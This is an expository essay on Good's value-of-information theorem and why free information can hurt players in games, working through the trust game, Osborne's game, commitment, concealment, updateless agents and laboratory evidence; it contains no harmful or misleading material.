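# When free information makes an agent worse off: is the fault in the knowledge or in missing commitment power?

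## Good's theorem and the claim that commitment removes its exceptions

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing without learning it. Utility is a number for how good the agent judges an outcome to be, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the agent gives each outcome. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of information is never negative if the information is free, meaning that getting it uses up no money, time or opportunity. An agent who meets the conditions of his theorem therefore never has a reason to turn free information down.

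Economists and philosophers have nonetheless described many situations in which free information predictably makes an agent worse off. Good's proof is valid, so each of these situations must violate one of his premises, but there is little agreement about what the situations show. On one view, the losses come from a lack of secrecy or commitment power rather than from the knowledge itself, because an agent who could hide what it knows, or bind itself in advance to a rule for using it, would lose nothing.

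### The theorem and its proof

Good's three-page note answered a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Ayer imagined someone about to bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between statements, both numbers are correct, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the one that rests on more evidence. Good answered that doing so pays in expectation. Torsell lists earlier versions of much the same argument by Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954.

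The proof compares two ways of facing a fixed menu of acts. The agent can choose now, or it can first learn which of several mutually exclusive results holds and then choose. Write P(e) for the probability the agent now gives to result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. An agent that chooses now has to take one act for all results, so the best it can expect is

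max over a of [ sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e) ].

An agent that learns first can take a different act after each result. Its prospects are worth

sum over e of [ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e) ].

Let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. After any result e, the best act is worth at least as much as a*, because a* is still available. Multiplying by P(e) and summing over the results preserves the inequality, so the agent's expected value is at least as high if it learns the result before choosing. It is strictly higher unless some single act is best after every result the agent thinks possible. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now* (2017), compare the agent to a government that may either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each State. A government that cares only about total income cannot end up with less by picking State by State.

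For example, a bettor can win or lose $1 on a horse at even odds and thinks the horse has an even chance of winning. Betting is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0, the same as staying out. A tipster offers a free forecast. He forecasts a win half the time, and either forecast has an 80% chance of being right. After a forecast of a win, the bet is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so the bettor takes it. After a forecast of a loss, the bet is worth −$0.60, so the bettor stays out and gets $0. Before hearing the tip, the bettor can therefore expect 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30, which is 30 cents more than without it. The bettor will still lose $1 on a false forecast of a win one time in ten, but Good's theorem concerns only what the agent can expect beforehand.

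### What the proof takes for granted

Good assumed that the agent updates by conditionalization, so that after learning e, its probability for any hypothesis h becomes its earlier probability for h given e. He also assumed that it maximizes expected utility, both now and later. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the agent must be certain in advance that it will do both. A prisoner should not look at the evidence if his captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Neither should a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent who is merely unsure how it will update must sometimes refuse free and relevant information. Agents whose preferences violate the rules of expected utility, as in the choices Maurice Allais described,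 may also want to avoid such information.

The possible results must exclude one another, and the agent must learn exactly which one holds. A glance at an unmarked clock may fail this condition, because what the agent can make out with the hand in one position overlaps with what it can make out with the hand in the next.

Finally, the information must not change the payoffs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, states this premise as an equation on which the utility of an act in a given state of the world is the same whether or not e is true. Skyrms adds that looking must not disturb the state or spoil the acts, and illustrates the failure with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, but he lights it early to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Similarly, in one of Schwarz's cases, a plot summary makes a crime novel less enjoyable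 to read, although the book itself is unchanged.

"Maximizes expected utility" can also be read in two ways. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose people who stay in bed are more often ill than people who get up. Staying in bed does not make anyone ill, so a follower of CDT ignores the correlation. A follower of EDT who cannot yet tell how he feels counts it as a reason to get up. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for EDT, because a decision to look at free information can itself be bad news. He argues that the theorem holds for CDT, provided the agent learns only about the state of the world. Schwarz disputes the claim about CDT, using cases in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.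 The payoffs can then depend on whether the agent looks, or on what it would do if it looked, even though it looks too late to have any causal effect on them.

### From acts to policies

A policy assigns an act to each thing the agent might learn, and it may assign the same act to all of them. With two acts and two possible forecasts, the bettor has four policies. Betting only after a forecast of a win is worth $0.30, betting only after a forecast of a loss is worth −$0.30, and always betting and never betting are each worth $0. A bettor who hears the forecast and then does what looks best carries out the best of the four. Good's premises guarantee that any agent who learns and then chooses will carry out the best available policy. Without them, the agent may carry out a different policy, even one it would have rejected beforehand.

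Ahmed and Salow therefore propose to replace Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality. According to it, an agent never loses by choosing from all the ways its act could depend on the answer to a question. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let M be the menu of acts and Q a question. Let M^Q be the menu of all policies that assign an act in M to each answer to Q.
2. For every act a in M, the larger menu contains the policy "do a whatever the answer". In every possible world this policy has the same outcome as a, so it is a under another description. Everything in M is therefore also in M^Q.
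3. The best item on a menu cannot be worse than the best item on a part of that menu. So the best policy in M^Q is at least as good, by the agent's present lights, as the best act in M.

The argument doesn't use conditionalization or expected utility. It requires only that the agent's preferences rank the options from better to worse without cycles, so that numbers can represent the ranking. Most of the decision theories that permit Allais's pattern meet this requirement. The answers to Q must exclude one another and cover every case so that the agent can follow a rule based on them, not because of anything to do with perception. For example, nobody can follow the rule "buy the car if it is Japanese, and don't if it has four-wheel drive" when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is both. The agent need not even learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that places a bet according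 to a fact the bettor will never find out.

Good's theorem holds again if we add two premises. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question. The second, which Ahmed and Salow call Equivalence, is that learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same outcome as choosing a policy in advance. The unmarked clock violates the first premise, and Allais's pattern violates Equivalence.

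Conditionality, offered as a repair of Good's theorem, also supplies the strongest argument for the view that knowledge is harmless and the trouble lies in missing commitment power. A commitment here is a binding choice of policy, made before the information arrives, that the later self cannot undo. An agent that can commit to any policy is choosing from M^Q. It can commit to doing what it would have done without the information if it fears how it will use it, or to a particular use that looks profitable. Equivalence no longer matters, because the later self cannot change the policy. Skyrms uses the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens to talk him out of his belief that the rocks are dangerous and arranges in advance to be unable to act on his new opinion.

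According to this argument, free information can hurt an agent only if it lacks the power to commit, because an agent with that power could ignore the news and keep its old payoff.

### The payoff of ignoring the news

That last step needs a further assumption, that ignoring the news yields exactly what the same act would have yielded without the news. In the proof of Conditionality, the assumption enters at step 2, where "do a whatever the answer" has the same outcome as a in every possible world. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, finds it in Savage's remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation". The assumption is hard to fault for someone betting alone on a horse, since a tip to the bettor does not change how the horse runs. Other people, however, may well act differently once they know what someone has heard. Wheeler also quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne,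 who grants Savage's point for a single decision-maker but adds, "In a game the same is not true".

Osborne's own example shows what goes wrong. Player 1 chooses a row, T or B, and Player 2 chooses a column, L, M or R. There are two equally likely states of the world. In state one the payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's first (Osborne leaves one parameter open, which is set here at one third):

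| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state two, the payoffs in columns M and R are swapped. If neither player knows the state, L is Player 2's best choice against either row. Against B, for instance, L gives Player 2 a certain 2, while M and R each give 3 in one state and 0 in the other, an average of 1.5. Player 1 expects L and therefore chooses B, so both get 2.

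Now suppose Player 2 learns the state for free before choosing, and Player 1 knows that he will. Whichever row Player 1 chooses, R now gives Player 2 more than L in state one, and M gives him more than L in state two. Player 1 therefore knows that he won't play L, so she chooses T, and his payoff falls from 2 to 1. He can't recover the loss by ignoring the information and playing L, because Player 1 has no way of expecting this and has already chosen T, and L against T gives him only 2/3.

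A visible commitment would help, meaning one that the other parties can observe or reliably predict. If Player 1 can see that Player 2 has bound himself to L, she goes back to B and he gets 2 again. "L whatever the state" then has the same payoff for him as L had before, and the argument from Conditionality succeeds. He can do even better by visibly binding himself to play L in state two and, in state one, R with only a small chance of L instead. Player 1 then still slightly prefers B, and Player 2's expected payoff is just under 2.5. A commitment that Player 1 neither sees nor suspects would not help, because she would still choose T.

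Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, proves a general result of this sort for games in which a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. If the receiver can commit to a rule that assigns actions to messages, first obtaining free public information about the fact never lowers her expected payoff. This is because the sender already knows the fact, so his best reply depends on the rule she has announced and not on her beliefs. If she keeps the rule she would have announced without the news, his reply does not change, and neither does her average payoff. The assumption about ignoring the news is therefore true in these games.

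The guarantee does not hold without commitment. In one of Whitmeyer's games, with three possible facts and three actions, a receiver who cannot commit has an expected payoff of about 1.288 without the public information and about 1.279 with it, even though she can choose how precisely she observes the sender's message. A receiver who can commit expects about 1.385 either way. She would break her committed rule if she could, because after one of the messages she knows exactly which fact holds and would prefer a different action from the one the rule assigns.

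### Where the fault might lie

Such losses have at least three competing explanations. The simplest is that the knowledge itself is at fault. This fits the spoiled crime novel, where no one else is involved and the reader's pleasure depends on not knowing. It seems much less plausible in Osborne's game, because Player 2's knowledge harms him only once Player 1 reacts to it.

A second diagnosis is that the harm comes from what others know about the agent's knowledge. The usual way to show that information can hurt is to compare the equilibria of two separate games. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's is a best reply to the others'.) Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that moving from one game to the other changes more than one player's information, since everyone also knows which game they are in. Neyman instead embeds both situations in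 one larger game, so that a single player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same, and proves that this player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This suggests that an agent can avoid the harm by concealing that it has learned something, so that others' beliefs about what it knows stay unchanged. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, analyses a game with the same structure as Osborne's, in which Player 2 gets 2 when ignorant, 1 when openly informed, and 3 when he knows the state but Player 1 wrongly thinks he does not. Concealment does not always protect players who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judge each act by its worst case. According to Liu, such players can lose from free information even when nobody knows they have it.

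The third diagnosis is missing commitment. Its defenders can accept everything in Liu's example and reply that Player 1 minds only what Player 2 will do with his knowledge, and would stop minding if he could commit not to use it. Sasaki's *Ignorance as a Commitment Device* reads the losses in this way and argues that they are common, because acquiring information can lower a player's equilibrium payoff under a broad class of conditions when others can observe that she acquires it. A theorem in Gossner's *Ability and knowledge* (2010) also supports this diagnosis. More information gives a player more strategies, and a player who has gained strategies can always be redescribed as one who has gained information. Having more options can hurt a player if the others know about them, as Player 2's ability to match his column to the state hurts him, and commitment works by removing options.

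Ignorance can also help an agent who cannot commit. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is viable but wants it to stay open either way. He would prefer to invest in new equipment only if the branch is viable, but he will invest in a failing branch if that saves it. If the officer watches his investments directly, he always invests, so she learns nothing and makes the right decision two times in three. If she instead relies on an intermediary who reports a failure to invest only half the time, the manager of a failing branch has nothing to gain by investing, and she decides correctly five times in six. The intermediary helps her only because she cannot bind herself to close just half of the branches that fail to invest. If she could, she would do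 equally well by watching the investments directly.

An agent may not have secrecy or commitment available, but some decision theorists hold that a better way of choosing would make both unnecessary. An updateful agent picks the act that looks best given everything it now knows. An updateless agent follows the best policy as judged by its prior beliefs, which are those it held before receiving the information in question, even when its present knowledge favours another act.

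Updateful and updateless agents act differently in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid him on heads. An updateful agent that sees heads keeps its money, since paying can no longer bring it anything. The predictor foresees this and pays it nothing on tails, so its expected gain before the toss is $0. An updateless agent pays on heads, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An updateful agent that could bind itself before the toss would commit to paying and get the same $450, so in this case updatelessness replaces a commitment device at no cost.

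How far this extends is disputed. In a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything unless someone punishes it specifically for having learned it, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that the agent can safely take in the information, but worries about how it chooses a policy. Making its actions depend on what others do can help it respond well to them, but can also let them exploit it. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the agent's prior, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Osborne's game shows a more basic limit. An updateless Player 2 would be willing to follow the policy worth nearly 2.5, but Player 1 will choose B only if she can tell that he is updateless.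 If she thinks he is updateful, she chooses T, and he gains nothing from being updateless.

We can distinguish the diagnoses by asking what would have prevented a particular loss. The remedy might be secrecy, a commitment (which others may or may not need to see), or being an updateless agent, who needs no commitment device. If neither secrecy nor commitment could have prevented the loss, that counts against the claim that knowledge is not at fault. If an updateless agent would have avoided a loss that no commitment could have prevented, perhaps because the agent never had an ignorant earlier self who could have made one, then updatelessness is more than a way to get the benefits of commitment without a device.

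## A trust game in which being known to be informed is what hurts

In Osborne's game, both players chose blindly, and the harm came from Player 1's reaction to what Player 2 would know. The harm arises in the same way in a simpler game, where only one player can learn anything and the other only decides whether to trust her. This makes it easier to try the remedies one at a time.

B decides whether to enter a venture with A. If he stays out, both get 0. If he enters, A either shares the proceeds, which gives each of them 2, or grabs them. Grabbing always leaves B with −4. It leaves A with 6 in state 1 and with −6 in state 2, and the two states are equally likely. (Perhaps a dealer in stolen goods is in town in state 1, and the police are in state 2.)

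Suppose first that A cannot learn the state and that B knows this. Her expected payoff from grabbing is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so she shares. B foresees this and enters, and both get 2.

Now suppose A learns the state for free before she acts, and B knows that she will. If he enters, she grabs in state 1, because 6 is more than 2, and shares in state 2. Entering is therefore worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 2 = −1 to B, so he stays out, and A gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get without the information.

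If A learns the state without B suspecting it, B enters as before. A then gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, at B's expense. The information is worth 2 to her if B doesn't know she has it and −2 if he does.

There is a fourth combination, in which A has learned nothing but B believes that she has. He stays out, and she gets 0. Her expected payoffs are then:

| | B thinks A is ignorant | B thinks A knows the state |
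|---|---|---|
| A is ignorant | 2 | 0 |
| A knows the state | 4 | 0 |

Whatever B thinks, A does at least as well knowing the state as not knowing it. When B switches from thinking she is ignorant to thinking she is informed, her payoff falls by 2 if she is ignorant and by 4 if she is informed. Once B thinks she is informed, her payoff is the same whether or not she is.

### Commitments that B can see and commitments that he cannot

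A's policy consists of a chance of grabbing in state 1 and a chance of grabbing in state 2. Grabbing in state 2 is bad for both players, so we can set that chance to zero. Let q be the chance that she grabs in state 1. If B enters, he expects

0.5 × [q × (−4) + (1 − q) × 2] + 0.5 × 2 = 2 − 3q,

and A expects

0.5 × [q × 6 + (1 − q) × 2] + 0.5 × 2 = 2 + 2q.

If A visibly binds herself to always sharing, q is 0, B enters, and she gets 2, the same as if she had never had access to the information. She can do better with a higher q, because B is willing to enter as long as q is no more than 2/3. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, and if we assume he enters, A gets 2 + 4/3 = 10/3. (Without that assumption, she can set q slightly lower and get slightly less.) She could, for example, hand the decision to an agent with instructions to roll a die in state 1 and share only on a one or a two. If she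 can visibly commit, A therefore gains from the information, since the best she could do without it was 2.

A commitment that B cannot see does not help A. Let r be the chance that B enters. Since he can't see A's policy, r does not depend on it, and her expected payoff is r × (2 + 2q). If r is above zero, this is highest when q is 1, so an A who chooses an unseen policy will grab whenever the state is 1, as she would without any commitment. B can work this out, so he expects −1 from entering and stays out. A then gets 0 even if she has secretly bound herself to share. If B had entered by mistake, the secret commitment would have reduced her expected payoff from 4 to 2.

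Being updateless helps A under the same condition. If B can recognise that she is updateless, the best policy by her prior is to grab in state 1 with probability 2/3. She carries it out without any device and gets 10/3. If B can't tell what kind of agent she is, her policy doesn't affect whether he enters, so the best policy by her prior is to grab in state 1 every time, as an updateful agent would.

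*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reviews two results that seem to make visible commitment very fragile. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that the advantage of committing first disappears, in equilibria where nobody randomizes, if the second player (here, B) observes the commitment with even slight noise. Felix Vardy showed in 2004 that the same happens if the second player has to pay even a tiny amount to observe it.

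The trust game has Vardy's problem. Suppose A can either bind herself to share or stay free, and B can pay a small fee c to check which she has done. If B were certain that A had bound herself, he would enter without checking. But then A would earn 4 by staying free, instead of 2. So A can't be certain to commit in any equilibrium.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that these results require the second player to be certain of what the first has done. In practice people are always a little unsure of one another's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so they will pay something to look. In the trust game a small doubt can arise even between rational players. In one equilibrium, A binds herself with probability 1 − c, where c is the fee for checking, while B checks half the time and enters without checking the other half. If the fee is 0.1, A binds herself nine times in ten. She gets 2 if she binds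 herself, and also 2 on average if she stays free, because she then gets 4 when B doesn't check and 0 when he does. The commitment keeps its full value for her. In another equilibrium, however, B never checks and never enters, and A has no reason to commit.

### Putting both situations into one game

The claim that open information costs A 2 comes from comparing two games. In one, B is sure that she is ignorant, and in the other he is sure that she is informed. Neyman objects to such comparisons because they change B's beliefs along with A's information. To hold B's beliefs fixed, we can let chance decide whether A learns the state. She learns it with probability p, and B knows p but not whether she has learned anything. He gets −1 on average from an informed A and 2 from an ignorant one, so entering is worth

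p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p.

B enters if p is at most 2/3, in which case an informed A gets 4 and an ignorant A gets 2. If p is higher, B stays out and both types of A get 0. The informed A therefore does at least as well as the ignorant one at every value of p.

This holds quite generally because B has to act without knowing which A he faces, so he treats both alike. The informed A can always get the ignorant A's payoff by doing what the ignorant A would have done. Savage remarked that a person is free to ignore an observation. That was false in Osborne's game, but it is true here because of how we set up the comparison. Neyman proved that a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

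Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use the same construction for a market with two firms, where the second firm may learn how much the first has decided to produce. If the second firm cannot see this and both know it, each gets 6. If it can see and both know it, the first firm produces more and gets 7, while the second gets 2. In the combined game, the second firm sees the first firm's choice with probability p. When p is 2/3 or less, both firms get 6 whether or not the second can see. When p is 3/4 or more, the second firm gets 2 either way. Between those values, the first firm has to randomize. Outside that middle range, seeing the rival's output is worth nothing to the second firm, because it already predicts the output correctly. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the second firm's loss to the rival's awareness that it knows more.

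Neyman's theorem does not imply that A should accept the information. When p is above 2/3, the only reason the informed A is no worse off than the ignorant one is that ignorance no longer helps her. And if A decides in public whether to look, she is choosing between the two games that Neyman declines to compare. She will get 0 if she looks and 2 if she refuses, so she should refuse, even though the theorem shows that the loss comes from B's beliefs.

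### Why A can rarely look in secret

Concealment gave A 4, more than any visible commitment could, but it is seldom available. Suppose looking is free and B can't see whether she looks. If he enters with probability r, her expected payoff is 4r if she looks and 2r if she refuses. Looking is never worse, and it is strictly better if there is any chance that he enters. B will therefore assume that she has looked, and he will stay out. A gets 0 even if she didn't look, because she can't show him that.

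Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, build this point into a general model of players who may refuse to read what someone sends them. They assume that a refusal is public and irrevocable. Otherwise it could not influence what the other players do, and reading would always be at least as good as refusing, as it is for someone deciding alone.

Concealment can still work if B has some reason to doubt that A is able to look. This doubt can be justified. If B knows that only half of the people in A's position ever get the chance to look, he still enters, and those who do get the chance earn 4. But A can't create this doubt at will. If the chance to look became common enough to push p above 2/3, B would stop entering, and even the people who never had the chance would lose out. Some players, such as Wei Dai's smart players, cannot hide what they know at all.

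Access to information can therefore do harm even when nobody observes it being used. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with an AI adviser that sees the state and chooses its messages to maximize a defender's payoff. The defender can guess which of two equally likely states holds or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between L and R. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

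| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Decline to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the adviser, the defender declines to guess, the attacker chooses R, and the defender gets 3. With the adviser, the defender can always guess correctly, which is worth 1 more than declining whether the attacker chooses L or R. The adviser therefore always reveals the state. The attacker never sees the adviser's messages but knows about the adviser, so he chooses L and the defender gets 2. If the attacker didn't know about the adviser, the defender would get 4. As in the trust game, the defender does best when secretly informed and worst when openly informed.

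In a second example by Mattsson and colleagues, the adviser knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can speak only in public. Without an adviser, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An adviser that can prove the defender strong will do so, because the attacker then gives up and the defender gets 3. Silence is therefore a sign of weakness, and the attacker responds to it with a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. Since the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, the adviser's presence lowers the average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

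In this second example, keeping quiet in the weak state conceals nothing. But if the adviser bound itself in advance to stay silent in both states, the attacker could infer nothing from its silence, and the defender would get 2 again. The same commitment would restore the payoff of 3 in the first example. Since commitment repairs both losses, the examples favour blaming missing commitment power over blaming a lack of secrecy.

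### How common such losses are

Sasaki holds that such losses are common and even calls excess information "almost always hurtful", though a reader might suspect that the payoffs in these games were chosen to produce a surprising result. Sasaki infers that official disclosure can harm the people it informs, and that a government wishing to protect an economic group should nearly always limit what it tells that group.

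We can test this against the trust game by varying how likely state 1 is. Call its probability s. An ignorant A shares as long as grabbing is worth less than 2, that is, as long as 6s − 6(1 − s) is less than 2, which holds when s is below 2/3. An openly informed A grabs with probability s, so B expects 2 − 6s from entering, and he enters when s is at most 1/3. Open information therefore has different effects in different ranges:

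| Probability of state 1 | A's payoff if ignorant | A's payoff if openly informed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 2 | 2 + 4s |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The loss occurs throughout the middle third of the range of probabilities for state 1, so slightly different payoffs would not remove it. But "almost always" is too strong for this game, because information doesn't hurt A outside that range. If state 1 is unlikely, B tolerates the occasional grab and A profits from what she knows. If it is very likely, B doesn't trust A even when she is ignorant, so she has no trust to lose by being informed.

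In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove a result that sounds even stronger. Apart from exceptional cases, every game permits some very small change to the noise in a player's signal that gives the player less information and a higher equilibrium payoff, unless we restrict which changes are allowed. They measure the information in a signal by a single number, usually its mutual information with the thing it is about, which is how far the signal shifts the probabilities on average (on a logarithmic scale). They then change the noise slightly and work out how much the player's equilibrium payoff changes for each unit of information gained or lost.

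The theorem covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that a player in such a game never does worse at equilibrium for receiving more information. The two results are compatible because they use "more information" in different senses. The theorem uses a numerical measure, on which a signal can carry more information in total while revealing less about what matters to the player. Bertschinger and colleagues themselves point out that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz rejected such measures because they allow information to have negative value even for someone deciding alone. The theorem is weak support for Sasaki because it does not show that players usually lose when they learn something in addition to what they already knew.

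*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a general class of games in which every player benefits from more information. The trust game lies between that class and zero-sum games. A's and B's interests conflict enough for her knowledge to threaten him, but overlap enough that she benefited when he entered. In a zero-sum game he would never have given her that benefit, so her knowledge could not lead him to withdraw it.

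### Refusing to look in the laboratory

If it helps to be seen as ignorant, people should sometimes turn down free information in public and accept it in private. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with a bargaining game over 100 points. A proposer and a responder each demand a number of points. They get what they demanded if their demands total no more than 100, and otherwise both get nothing. The proposer moves first, but before he does, the responder irrevocably decides whether she will see his demand.

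The information here is about the other player's act rather than a state of the world, but the reason for refusing it is similar. If the proposer knows that the responder will see his demand, he can ask for 99 and leave her to choose between 1 and nothing. If he knows that she won't see it, he can't pressure her this way, and an even split is the obvious target for both. In one treatment, the proposer learned whether the responder had chosen to see his demand before he made it. In another, he knew only that she had made a choice, so theory predicts that she will always look.

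The experiments took place at the University of Copenhagen in 2006, with 254 participants across four treatments, 72 of them in the visible treatment and 44 in the unseen one. Each participant kept one role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The averages over all rounds were as follows:

| | Proposer learns the decision | Proposer does not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who refused to look | 70.7% | 18.2% |
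| Responder's points after refusing | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Responder's points after looking | 31.2 | 33.7 |

Responders who refused to look earned about 15 points more than those who looked when the proposer knew of their choice, and about 12 fewer when he did not. The comparison is imperfect because responders chose whether to look, and in the visible treatment they looked much more often in the early rounds. But the proposers' demands fit the same pattern. Proposers demanded exactly 50 in about 90% of cases when they knew the responder had refused to look, and 63 on average when they knew she would look.

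Responders took time to learn this. Fewer than 40% refused to look in the first round of the visible treatment, but more than 85% did so near the end. Estimates by Poulsen and Roos suggest that they learned partly from experience, because responders who had earned more from refusing were more likely to refuse again. In the unseen treatment, most responders looked from the start. People seem to see readily that free information can be useful but take longer to see that it can harm them.

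Responders who looked also lost much less than the theory predicts, which is that they would get 1 point at most. Proposers had reason to be moderate, because in a treatment where the responder always saw the demand, 70% of responders facing a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, so that both got nothing. Responders' readiness to do this partly served as a commitment, even though acting on it was against their interest once they faced such a demand.

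A later experiment is closer to the trust game because players could learn which game they were in. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired participants and showed each pair two possible games. Each player decided separately whether to find out, for free, which one they would play, and the other player was told of this decision before the game began. Depending on the version of the experiment, both games were of common interest, both were of conflicting interests, or there was one of each. Kandel and colleagues found that participants understood that turning information down can lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their refusals fitted the predictions for rational players. Since the other player always heard of the decision, these results concern only visible ignorance. The evidence that visibility makes the difference comes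 from Poulsen and Roos.

### Whether ignorance is itself a commitment

The title of Sasaki's paper calls ignorance a commitment device, and in the trust game the description fits. If A is publicly ignorant, she gets 2, the same as if she knows the state and has publicly bound herself to share. In both cases B enters because he knows she won't grab.

In Taneva and Wiseman's business example, a government agency wants to buy an internet service and publishes a report from which bidders can work out which of two solutions it needs. If a small company reads the report, it will invest in the right solution and bid low. A large rival anticipates this and also bids low, leaving the small company with a payoff of 1. If the rival can see that the small company hasn't read the report, it knows the company would rather not gamble on an investment. The rival therefore expects a high bid and bids high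 itself, and the small company's payoff is 2. The company can make its ignorance credible by submitting its bid before the report appears, or too soon afterwards to have read it.

A can do even better with partial ignorance. Suppose she publicly arranges to learn about the state only through an alarm, which sounds with probability 2/3 in state 1 and never in state 2. When it sounds, she knows that the state is 1, and she grabs. When it doesn't, the probability of state 1 is 1/4, so grabbing is worth 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 6 = −3, and she shares. B faces the same chance of a grab as under A's best commitment, so he enters and she gets 10/3. She needs no promise to bind her to this policy, because she prefers to follow it at every point.

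Whitmeyer proves a related result for his sender-receiver games. If the receiver has only two actions, then in a large class of these games she does as well by choosing how precisely to observe the message as she would by committing to her actions. Free public information beforehand then never hurts her. This does not extend to every game with more actions, as his three-action example showed.

Unlike other commitments, ignorance can bind A only to an act that looks best to her while she is ignorant. Suppose that state 1 has a probability of 0.9. Grabbing is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 to an ignorant A, more than the 2 she gets from sharing, so B will not trust her. Partial ignorance can't help either, because A shares only after a signal that leaves state 1 with a probability of 2/3 or less. State 2 must therefore make up at least a third of the cases in which she shares. Since state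 2 has a probability of only 0.1, she can share at most 30% of the time, and B enters only if she shares at least two-thirds of the time. A visible promise to share would still bring him in and earn her 2.

Ignorance thus helps A only when it works as a commitment, which fits the view that her problem is a lack of commitment power. A defender of the opposite view could reply that ignorance may have been her only commitment device, and that looking in public destroyed it and so caused her loss. This is correct as an account of what happened. But looking caused the loss by destroying B's reason to trust her, and a visible commitment would give him another one. She could then keep her knowledge and get 10/3, instead of the 2 she would have got by refusing to look.

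Others can react to an agent's power to commit, much as they react to its knowledge. Taneva and Wiseman show that players who can refuse information are sometimes all worse off than if they had been forced to look, because whoever supplies the information anticipates this and supplies something different. B can't react in this way in the trust game, because he can only enter or stay out once he has seen A's policy. The problem is more serious in Chicken when both players can commit.

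## Wei Dai's smart players, who cannot hide what they know

In the trust game, A would have done best by learning the state in secret. The cryptographer Wei Dai described players who cannot do this in a short text called "Smart Losers". On his website, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he summed it up as "a game where the smarter players lose". Some people are much more intelligent than others, so natural selection had variation to work on, and Dai wondered why evolution had not made us all much smarter. Large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make births difficult, but he suggested that intelligence also has a social disadvantage.

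### The payoffs and the condition for cooperation

In each round of Dai's game, a large population splits into random pairs, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 0 each. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets −10. The game never ends, but a payoff in the next round is worth only d times as much to players as the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1.

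If every result becomes public, the players can use a blacklist to keep up cooperation. Everyone starts in good standing, and anyone who defects against a player in good standing goes on the list. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against those on the list, who therefore get 0 in each round instead of 2.

Now suppose that only half of the results become public, at random, and that the population is so large that two players never expect to meet again. A player who defects gains 1 immediately and has an even chance of losing 2 in every later round. All later rounds together are worth d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) times as much as a single round now, so his expected loss is

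0.5 × 2 × d/(1 − d) = d/(1 − d).

This is at least 1 if d is at least 1/2, so cooperation survives as long as the players value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Dai then adds some "smart" players. They recognise the pattern in the pseudorandom mechanism that hides results, so they know in advance whether a round will be public. Everyone knows which players are smart. A smart player defects in private rounds, where she risks nothing by doing so, and cooperates in public rounds to protect her reputation.

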